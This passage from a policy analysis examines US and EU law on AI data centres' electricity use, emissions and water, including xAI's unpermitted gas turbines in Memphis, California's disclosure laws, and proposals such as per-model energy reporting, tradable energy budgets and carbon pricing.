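The other provision requires federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had declined to take control of how large users connect to the grid, leaving the matter mostly to the states, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the new law's four authors, estimates that data centres will pay about $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than before.

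An extra $3.5 billion a year comes to about $20 per MWh when spread over the roughly 176 TWh that US data centres used in 2023, and less as consumption grows. This would add at most about $1.2 million to the cost of the hypothetical run. Hiring its 20,000 accelerators at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost $86 million, so the charge adds around 1.4%, too little to make anyone train a smaller model. The charge is for wires, so it is the same whether the electricity comes from a wind farm or a coal plant.

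Other bills also treat data centres as a problem for electricity costs more than for the climate. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Hale, 2026, *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*), but Heinrich blocked it in the Senate because he thought it didn't go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill*). Senator Josh Hawley's *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make existing data centres that use the grid apply for a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate", which a data centre could earn while running entirely on coal.

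### The Clean Air Act and xAI's turbines

The strictest federal rules apply when a data centre burns its own fuel. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a company generally needs a permit before it builds or runs a significant source of air pollution. The permit limits pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. State or local agencies issue most of these permits under EPA supervision. A data centre that takes all its power from the grid needs a permit only for its backup generators.

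xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, showed how much depends on the permit. In 2024 it opened a huge data centre called Colossus in south Memphis, Tennessee, near the mostly Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The grid could not supply enough power in time, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. The Southern Environmental Law Center, acting for the civil rights group NAACP, counted 35 of them from the air and alleged that xAI was running them without any permit. It estimated that they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than any other industrial site in the city.

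The county health department held that turbines staying less than a year needed no permit because they were temporary "non-road engines", a category meant for things like portable generators. In July 2025 it nevertheless granted a permit for 15 turbines with a total capacity of 247 megawatts, valid until 2 January 2027. The permit caps nitrogen oxides at 87 tons a year. Even allowing for the smaller number of turbines, the cap is more than 80% below the campaigners' estimate.

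The EPA then rejected the county's theory in a January 2026 rule on new turbines, which clarified that being portable does not make a turbine a non-road engine. The rule didn't penalise xAI, and it set looser standards for turbines that stay at a site for up to two years.

By then the dispute had moved a few miles south to Southaven, Mississippi, where an xAI subsidiary was running 27 turbines for a second data centre. Mississippi's regulator had also accepted that temporary turbines needed no permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines, and in April the NAACP sued xAI in federal court over the turbines it had already been running. The Clean Air Act lets citizens bring such suits, and courts can impose penalties of more than $120,000 a day for each violation. That is a far greater threat than anything in the EU's data-centre rules, but paying the penalties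 may still be cheaper for a company spending billions on chips than waiting for a grid connection.

The permit does much less for the climate. If the 15 Memphis turbines ran all year at full power and emitted 550 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, a plausible figure for simple turbines, they would release about 1.2 million tonnes, 50 times the hypothetical run's emissions on the dirtier grid. Under a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, the Act's main construction permit covers greenhouse gases only if the plant emits enough of some other pollutant to need that permit anyway. The Memphis permit's limits on smog-forming pollution keep the plant below the thresholds for a "major" source, so xAI also avoided any limit on its carbon dioxide.

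Senator Markey's office reports that he has objected to a proposed EPA rule, which he says would weaken these permits further to speed up data centres. The EPA had already announced in 2025 that it wanted to let companies start building the parts of a site that don't pollute before they have a permit. That would make it harder to refuse a permit for the turbines, because the building beside them could already be half finished.

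### Greenhouse gases

The EPA has almost entirely stopped regulating greenhouse gases. In June 2025 it proposed repealing its limits on emissions from power stations. In February 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that these gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. States and environmental groups have challenged that repeal in court.

The federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires any site that emits more than 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year to report its emissions, which the EPA publishes. The threshold covers only emissions from the site itself, not those from generating the electricity it buys. If the hypothetical run used grid electricity, its emissions would not count towards any data centre's total. If it were powered by on-site turbines emitting 550 grams per kWh, emissions would be about 32,800 tonnes and the site would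 have to report. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending the programme for nearly every industry.

Large power stations that sell electricity must still measure their carbon dioxide emissions under a separate provision from 1990, which the EPA cannot repeal by itself, so researchers can still calculate the carbon intensity of the grid. Turbines that serve only one data centre don't sell electricity, so the provision probably doesn't cover them. This gap matters more as more AI companies build their own power plants.

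Power stations in California, Washington and much of the north-east must buy allowances for their carbon emissions, and they pass on some of the cost. At $30 a tonne, allowances for the hypothetical run on the dirtier grid would cost about $714,000, whereas the same run in Texas would incur no charge because the state has no carbon price.

### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve or fund it. It doesn't apply to the many private data centres that are on private land and have no federal permit or funding. Where it applies, the agency must publish its study but can approve the project whatever the study finds, so the law is at level 3.

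The scope of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has been shrinking. In May 2025 the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the oil drilling that the railway would encourage. By the same logic, an agency that approves a power line to a data centre may be able to ignore the gas plant that supplies the power. Two months later Trump ordered agencies to find ways to exempt large data centres from detailed review, and to presume that federal money covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA.

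BAAJA cuts the time opponents have to sue over an energy project from up to five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). That is enough time for a national campaign group with staff lawyers, but probably not for a neighbourhood association that first hears of a pipeline when construction starts.

Markey has also circulated an early draft of a bill for assessing proposed data-centre sites, including their effects on water, noise, wildlife and electricity bills. The draft text in the Office of Senator Markey's *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts* still leaves blank the number of miles within which to measure noise.

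### California's climate disclosure laws

California's SB 253, passed in 2023, comes closest to making AI developers publish their emissions. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $1 billion that do business in the state, wherever they are based. It covers both OpenAI and Anthropic and, unlike the EU's reporting directive, has no employee threshold.

The first reports were due on 10 August 2026 and covered emissions from a company's own sites and from the energy it buys. The state's air regulator told companies they could use whatever data they were already collecting. Reporting of emissions from suppliers starts in 2027. This second stage matters more for AI because it usually includes the electricity used by rented servers. The first round therefore showed the emissions of cloud companies such as Google and Microsoft much better than those of the developers that rent from them.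 Companies must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which calls for both location-based and market-based figures for purchased electricity, but they don't have to report AI's emissions separately.

The maximum penalty is $500,000 a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, so the law depends mostly on companies not wanting to be seen breaking it.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report the risks climate change poses to them, such as a drought that leaves a data centre short of cooling water. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both SB 261 and SB 253, arguing that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on a controversial subject. In November 2025 a federal appeals court suspended SB 261 during the appeal but refused to suspend SB 253. California stopped enforcing SB 261's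 January 2026 deadline, but some companies published reports anyway.

### State rules for data centres

State laws that make data centres report their own energy or water use have been harder to pass. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on water reporting, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid requirements without understanding their full effect on the industry. His argument is circular, since the reports were meant to supply some of that understanding. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes another California proposal, which would count a facility with as little as 10 kilowatts of equipment as a data centre, a hundredth of the EIA's threshold. In 2025 Minnesota instead brought in state water officials early when a planned data centre would need a great deal of water.

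States have moved much faster on electricity prices. In 2025, Ohio's regulator approved one of the best-known special tariffs. For up to 12 years, new data centres above 25 megawatts in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) describes such tariffs as a way to weed out speculative projects. If a utility plans for every announced project, it may build gas plants that nobody needs.

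These tariffs can weaken the incentive to use less power. If the data centre with the hypothetical run signs up for 27.6 megawatts and then installs better chips that cut its needs to 22, it still pays for 23.5. The last 1.5 megawatts of the reduction save it no money, so it might as well use them for more computing.

A 2025 Texas law requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to tell the grid operator about their backup generators and accept power cuts during emergencies. This protects the grid, but backup generators often run on diesel, so using them may worsen local air quality.

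In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year, and other towns and counties have followed. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause for large sites in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national moratorium, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers, companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. A moratorium is the bluntest form of level 5 because it sets a limit of zero on new sites, but existing sites can still use as much electricity as before.

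### The frontier-AI laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on the most capable AI models. They focus on catastrophic risk, and none of them requires developers to record, publish or reduce energy use. SB 53, for instance, defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property, through such things as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Steady emissions from a data centre don't fit that definition. SB 53 comes closest to addressing energy use in its plan for a public computing cluster, which is meant to support AI that is "sustainable", among other qualities, but this is level 1 at best.

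SB 53 would not even apply to the hypothetical run, whose 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations fall short of its threshold of 10²⁶.

### Which rules would catch training, and which inference

Most American thresholds depend on a site's size, and this treats training and inference very differently. At a PUE of 1.15 the hypothetical run draws 27.6 megawatts. The finished chatbot, with its 100 million prompts a day, averages only one megawatt. Suppose each has a building to itself, both on the grid:

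| Rule | Applies from | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA survey (proposed) | 1 MW of computing capacity | Yes, in national totals | Probably, since capacity must exceed the average |
| BAAJA reporting by utilities | Sales to data centres | In the utility's total | In the utility's total |
| AEP Ohio tariff | More than 25 MW | Yes, if in Ohio | No |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act (bill) | More than 50 MW | No | No |
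| Texas law on large users | 75 MW | No | No |
| SB 253 | $1 billion in revenue | In the company's total | In the company's total |
| Frontier-AI laws | No energy duty | No | No |

The Clean Air Act would apply to either building if it had turbines on site, because turbines pollute in the same way whatever the servers are doing.

Training sites are often hundreds of megawatts and exceed every size threshold here. Inference is easier to spread across smaller sites. A company could serve a popular model from forty 20-megawatt buildings, 800 megawatts in all, and none would reach the bill's 50-megawatt threshold. Since inference can account for most of a model's electricity use, a threshold based on the company's total would work better than one based on each building.

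### Washington or the states?

The case for federal rules is strong in principle, since carbon dioxide affects the climate wherever it is emitted and an operator with sites in twenty states would prefer one federal form to twenty state ones. State rules can also shift emissions elsewhere. Heinrich opposes moratoria because data centres would go "to the places with the lowest standards", as quoted in E&E News' *Heinrich releases data center energy plan*.

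But that is an argument for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Federal preemption, where national law overrides state law, is a fair exchange only if the national law sets rules of its own. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation without a federal standard to replace the state rules, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Center for American Progress Action pointed out that the ban's definitions covered physical equipment as well as software, and that it spared state laws that made AI data centres easier to build. A state could therefore have sped up a data centre's construction but perhaps not required it to report its water use. Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws was drafted more carefully, and called for a national law that would not override most state rules on data-centre infrastructure.

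States are better placed to deal with water, noise and local air pollution, which depend on the site. They have also been willing to act while Congress argued, but they aren't reliably stricter than the federal government. Local and state regulators let xAI run turbines without permits, and the Trump administration's EPA rejected their reasoning.

Environmentalists have good reason to be divided over faster permitting. Wind and solar farms are often far from the data centres that need their power, and reviews of power lines that cross several states can take a decade. BAAJA gives the federal government more authority to approve such lines, according to the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*. Better connections would also give companies less excuse for arrangements like xAI's.

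The same law makes gas pipelines easier to build, which is one reason the Sierra Club opposed it. Two academics, Cha and Kircher (2026), warned Congress in *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* that it would speed up data centres against voters' wishes and do little or nothing for their bills. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who also helped write the law, wants it to produce more renewable energy, but Portuondo (2026) notes in *Trump signs permitting bill into law* that Trump has not been keen to support that. The day before Trump signed the law, the EPA issued a rule that sharply limits states' power to review pipelines and other energy projects under the Clean Water Act. For at least the next two years, an administration that prefers gas will decide which projects move fastest.

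## Which new legal instruments could close the gaps?

Neither the EU nor the United States requires AI companies to publish how much energy each model uses, and neither limits total use. Most proposals for new law address one of these gaps. Academic lawyers concentrate on disclosure and standards, while campaign groups also want limits. The main alternative is a carbon price, which might cut emissions without any rules specific to AI.

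### Publishing each model's energy use

*The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven jurisdictions. Only the EU had binding energy disclosure rules for individual models, and none required companies to publish the energy used for inference or where the computing happens.

Reports on whole data centres can't fill this gap, because models differ greatly in energy use. In tests for the AI Energy Score, "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as their base model. Two data centres could have identical reports even if one answered hundreds of times as many questions per kilowatt-hour.

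The 2026 paper would make providers publish, for each major AI system:

- annual totals for energy, water and carbon
- the number of queries, and how much their energy use varies
- the share of answers that come from a store of earlier ones, which takes little energy
- the regions where the computing happens, and whether it uses the local grid

The details would let outsiders check the totals. At the median of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, the chatbot from the hypothetical training run uses 8,760 MWh a year. If 1% of the prompts use reasoning and take 30 times the energy, the true total is about 11,300 MWh, but the median stays the same.

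The list omits a large share of AI computing. According to figures cited in the paper, final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. A law that covered only finished models would miss most of that, so companies should also publish a total for all their AI computing.

Compulsory publication would require amending Article 53 of the AI Act and its annexes. For consumers, Ebert and colleagues suggest adding an energy score to the Consumer Rights Directive, which already provides for a repairability score on some goods. In Britain, the National Engineering Policy Centre wants data centres to report how much of their work goes to each use, which could show AI's share of their electricity.

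Companies will object that the figures reveal trade secrets. According to the 2026 paper, energy use depends on too many factors at once, such as the model's design, the grouping of requests and the cooling, for a rival to work out any one of them. This is convincing for energy and location, but less so for query numbers, which would show rivals how popular a product is. A law could make the annual totals public and limit access to query numbers to the AI Office and approved researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives such researchers access to data from large online platforms.

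Open models raise another difficulty because thousands of people adapt them. In *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026) propose a voluntary system for recording the footprint of every version. They estimate that adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3 took between 0.5 and 3 times as much computing as the original. But they count only 146 known versions at no more than 500 chip-hours each, which adds up to at most 73,000 chip-hours, under 1% of the original's 7.7 million. Unless there are thousands of large unrecorded versions, a disclosure law could exempt small adaptations and miss very little of the computing.

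### Making developers consider a smaller model

In 2024 Ebert and colleagues proposed a compulsory sustainability impact assessment. A developer would compare several designs, including simple statistical methods and software without AI, on performance and environmental impact. If several performed comparably, the developer would have to choose the greenest of them, which puts the proposal at level 4 on the five-level scale. Hacker's *Sustainable AI Regulation* (2024) similarly calls for "sustainability by design".

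The environmental assessment would cover every AI system, whatever its risk class. Legislators could add environmental risks to Article 9 for high-risk systems and to Article 55 for the most capable models, but other AI systems would need a new article.

Applying the duty regardless of energy use would be excessive. The hypothetical recruitment system uses 2.4 MWh a year, worth a few hundred euros, so the assessment would probably cost more than it saved. For example, a threshold of 1,000 MWh a year would exempt that system but cover both the training run and the chatbot. The word "comparable" is a harder problem, because a developer who wants the largest model can nearly always find some test on which it does better. The duty would therefore achieve little unless an authority could reject the comparison.

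The 2026 paper also proposes letting users turn off generative AI in search engines and other software where they don't need it, and choose a "green model" as their default. Reasoning would stay off until the user turned it on. Ebert and colleagues admit that "unnecessary" AI will become harder to define as companies build it into basic functions. The reasoning default is easier to write into law. If reasoning takes 30 times the energy, someone who used it for one prompt in ten instead of all of them would use about 87% less energy.

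### Efficient buildings and clean power

The Commission already plans minimum standards for data centres, but others want stronger rules. Ebert and colleagues propose extending Germany's PUE limits and renewable-energy targets across the EU. *From innovation to overshoot* (2025), by the European environmental group ECOS, calls for binding targets for the sector's energy use and emissions. The National Engineering Policy Centre proposes banning the use of drinking water for cooling.

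An operator can keep expanding without worsening its PUE or water score. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) call this the "efficiency paradox" in *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*. They want operators to explain trade-offs between energy and water, standards that reflect local water shortages, and a system for tracking when efficiency gains run out. They also claim that pursuing good scores drives operators to build larger sites, but this is not very convincing, since demand for AI is a much more obvious reason to build. Their remedies would produce better information but would not stop any site from growing.

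Critics of existing renewable targets want "additionality", meaning that only newly built wind or solar capacity counts. Otherwise a data centre can buy clean power that another customer would have used, leaving that customer with gas. Ebert and colleagues suggest requiring AI companies to create new renewable sources to offset their extra demand. ECOS supports strict additionality, and so does *Within Bounds*, a 2025 Green Screen Coalition statement that more than 100 civil-society groups signed.

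There is less agreement about where to build renewable projects. The National Engineering Policy Centre favours "emissionality", which gives priority to projects that displace the most fossil fuel. The Green Screen Coalition rejects the way Amazon and Meta use this idea, because a company could claim to run on renewables while its own data centre burned gas. For the climate alone, emissionality has the stronger case, since a solar farm that replaces coal power cuts emissions more than one on a grid that is already clean. But a company has to estimate what emissions would have been without its solar farm, and it can easily exaggerate them. A distant solar farm also doesn't help people who live beside the data centre's gas turbines.

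The EU could add such requirements to its energy directives through the ordinary legislative procedure. If it used its environmental powers instead, every member state's government would have to agree to any measure that significantly affected a member state's choice of energy sources.

The National Engineering Policy Centre concedes that new requirements may deter data centres from coming to Britain in the short term, but argues that EU law already requires many of the same measures. That overstates EU law, which mainly requires reporting and does not ban cooling with drinking water. A better argument is that developers such as xAI seem to care most about getting power quickly, so a rule on cooling water is unlikely to affect where they build.

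### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency makes AI cheaper to use, and economists measure the resulting rebound effect as the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. Suppose the chatbot's developer halves its energy per prompt:

| | Prompts a day | Energy per prompt | Energy a day | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million | 0.24 Wh | 24 MWh | – |
| Use rises by half | 150 million | 0.12 Wh | 18 MWh | 50% |
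| Use rises two and a half times | 250 million | 0.12 Wh | 30 MWh | 150% |

In the last row total consumption goes up, a result known as the Jevons paradox.

Web search shows how growth can swamp efficiency. Google put an average search at 0.3 watt-hours in 2009, when people made about 792 billion searches a year. They now make about 5 trillion. If each used 0.24 watt-hours, like a median Gemini prompt, the total would be five times the 2009 figure. (The 2026 paper gives a sixfold increase in energy, but that is roughly the growth in searches alone.)

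But growth that follows an efficiency gain may have other causes. People also use AI more because it has improved and because companies have built it into other products. Raza and colleagues, who think rebound is a serious problem, acknowledge that nobody has firmly established the causal effect.

The size of the rebound effect probably depends on the kind of efficiency. At an assumed $100 per MWh, electricity for the hypothetical training run costs about $6 million, compared with $86 million to rent the chips. A better cooling system that saved a quarter of the electricity would lower the total cost by less than 2%, too little to encourage much extra training. A technique that halved the number of chips needed would nearly halve the cost, and might encourage much more training. Rebound is therefore a weak objection to efficiency standards for buildings, but a good reason not to rely on model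 efficiency to reduce total consumption.

### Conditions in public contracts

Governments can also set environmental conditions when they buy AI. The National Engineering Policy Centre wants environmental criteria in Britain's guidelines for buying AI, in government business cases and in bids for research funding. To win a contract, suppliers would then have to provide figures that the AI Act keeps confidential.

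EU procurement law already lets public buyers compare bids by life-cycle cost, including the cost of emissions, but doesn't require it. This method works better for buses than for chatbots, because a chatbot's energy use adds little to the price of a bid. A city that sends a million prompts a month, at 0.24 watt-hours each, uses 2.9 MWh a year, so electricity and carbon together would add only a few hundred euros. The city would do better to set a maximum energy use per prompt, or to reject bids that don't report it.

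Making such conditions compulsory would take legislation. The obvious place for them is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026 and includes measures on public procurement, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. But sustainability is optional in at least one part of the proposal. The law firm Arthur Cox says a data centre could become a "strategic project" by meeting two of several criteria, only one of which concerns highly sustainable or innovative features.

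Strict procurement conditions might leave a small city with few bidders, and public bodies buy only part of the AI that companies sell. But once a supplier has measured its energy per prompt for one government, it can give the same figure to every other customer at almost no cost.

### Caps on consumption

The Green Screen Coalition wants governments to impose moratoria or caps on data centres' energy demand, and to put schools, hospitals and households first where power is scarce. Hacker's article also lists consumption caps and restrictions on training data as options. In 2024 Ebert and colleagues suggested keeping training and recreational uses of AI out of peak hours, and giving companies tradable energy budgets.

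Suppose a government gives two developers tradable energy budgets of 50,000 MWh each. The hypothetical run needs 59,600 MWh, so its developer must buy 9,600 MWh of the other's budget, leaving the other with 40,400 MWh. The combined budget stays at 100,000 MWh however cheap AI becomes, so a rebound in demand cannot push the two developers' total energy use above that limit.

Local caps can use existing planning and grid rules, but an EU-wide budget would need a new law. Officials would have to separate AI from other computing and decide which uses count as recreation. The budget would also treat electricity from wind and coal alike. That makes sense where the grid is short of capacity, as in Dublin, because electricity from either source takes up the same capacity. Limiting emissions directly is a more sensible way to protect the climate.

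### Does a carbon price make AI rules unnecessary?

The EU Emissions Trading System caps emissions and issues a matching number of allowances, each permitting one tonne. Power stations and factories must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and can buy and sell allowances. The system covers about 40% of the EU's emissions, according to the European Commission (2025), and has helped to halve emissions from power, heat and industry since 2005.

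Suppose the hypothetical run takes place in Frankfurt and causes 23,800 tonnes of emissions. The power stations that supply its electricity need 23,800 more allowances. Because the total number of allowances is fixed, the price rises slightly, until a cement works or another power station finds it cheaper to cut its own emissions than to buy allowances. Total emissions therefore don't change. Similarly, a law that halved the run's electricity use would free 11,900 allowances for somebody else to use.

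Under a fixed emissions cap, EU rules aimed at AI's operational emissions would mostly change who emits rather than the total emitted. The carbon price may have little effect on AI itself, because at an assumed €75 a tonne, the allowances would cost about €1.8 million, roughly 2% of the cost of renting the chips.

In practice the cap can change. A reserve withdraws some allowances when there are too many spare ones, and under rules from 2023 the EU cancels whatever the reserve holds above 400 million. Extra demand from AI uses up spare allowances, so the reserve withdraws and cancels fewer. At the usual withdrawal rate of 24% a year, 10 million tonnes of extra emissions would leave 2.4 million more allowances on the market after the first year. In April 2026 the Commission proposed loosening the reserve to hold prices down, which BISI's *EU Emissions Trading System Reform* describes as a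 political decision.

Future caps are also political decisions, and high allowance prices create pressure to relax them. Frontier Economics (2026) reported that the chemical industry and several member states had suggested weakening the price path or, at the extreme, abandoning the system. CE Delft's *Potential impacts of lowering the ETS LRF* (2026) modelled caps that fall more slowly and found that, to meet the EU's 2040 target, sectors such as buildings, farming and transport would have to make up the difference, losing between 3% and a third of their own emissions budget. If AI pushes up the allowance price and politicians respond by issuing more allowances, AI will have raised total emissions despite the cap.

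The cap also doesn't cover emissions from a training run in Texas. The Swiss consultancy INFRAS warns of "carbon leakage", in which computing moves to places without a carbon price. High electricity prices already have a similar effect. Carbon Pulse's *EU electricity prices too high to catch data centre boom* (2025) reports that speakers at a 2025 conference expected AI to have little impact on EU emissions because power in Europe is too expensive. The EU's carbon border charge covers imports such as steel and cement, but not AI services.

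Hacker's article raises the possibility of including AI in the EU Emissions Trading System. For servers on the EU grid, this would charge for the same emissions twice, because power stations already pay for them. For models trained abroad, it would cover emissions that the system currently misses. Aviation provides a precedent. In 2011, the Court of Justice allowed the EU to charge airlines for emissions from entire flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside its airspace. After protests from the United States, China and others, the EU suspended the charge for most long-haul flights. A charge on American AI companies would probably meet at least as much resistance.

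Carbon allowances also don't cover water, mining, most of the emissions from making chips in Asia, or the nitrogen oxides from generators near homes. So although a carbon price is a strong argument against extra emissions limits for data centres on the EU grid, it is a poor argument against disclosure, water standards or any rule that covers computing abroad.

Relocation would make some of the other proposals easier to avoid than others. Training is the easiest workload to move because no user is waiting for an answer. A developer could avoid a cap or a building standard in Frankfurt by moving a training run to Texas. But it would have to withdraw a model from the EU to avoid a disclosure duty on models sold there, and few companies would give up so large a market to keep an energy figure secret.

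### What international law requires

Four international texts bear on AI's footprint, and none of them binds companies directly:

| Text | Does it bind states? | What it means for AI's footprint |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, climate opinion (2025) | Not itself, but the duties it describes do | States must control emissions, including those of private companies |
| UN Environment Assembly resolutions | No | Requests for cooperation and research |
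| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | No | Everyone involved in AI should reduce its impact |
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Yes, if they ratify it and once it is in force | No specific duty on energy or emissions |

The International Court of Justice's opinion of July 2025 has the most legal weight, although it does not deal with AI specifically. The Court held that customary law, as well as treaties, requires states to take proper care to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty therefore applies to the United States, which left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. The duty includes regulating private companies, and a state may breach it by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels. A government that approved gas-fired data centres without considering their emissions would be open to challenge. But the Court set no limit for any sector, and it can hear a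 case between states only if both accept its jurisdiction.

The UN Environment Assembly, where the world's governments discuss environmental policy, considered AI's sustainability at its December 2025 session. The Assembly's resolutions can assign work to the UN Environment Programme but create no duties for companies.

More than 190 countries have adopted non-binding recommendations on AI ethics that cover the environment, according to UNEP's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). In the text reproduced in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), UNESCO asks everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle to reduce the system's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint. This request would be level 4 if it were binding.

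The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, but its duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country also decides whether to apply those duties to private companies or deal with the companies in some other way.

Non-binding texts can still shape national law. Panama's Bill 41357 would require institutions that develop AI to strive to reduce their carbon footprint, in wording very close to UNESCO's. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found 36 government frameworks on AI's environmental impact, of which only six have legal force. Even six seems too high, because it includes Panama's bill, which legislators had not yet passed.

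Ebert and colleagues propose a Global AI Compact under the United Nations, with the same disclosure rules and user rights everywhere, so that companies would gain nothing by moving to another country. They accept that this is unlikely in the present political climate, and suggest that researchers and companies agree on a common measurement method in the meantime. Even a binding compact would rely on each government to pass its own law and enforce it against companies.
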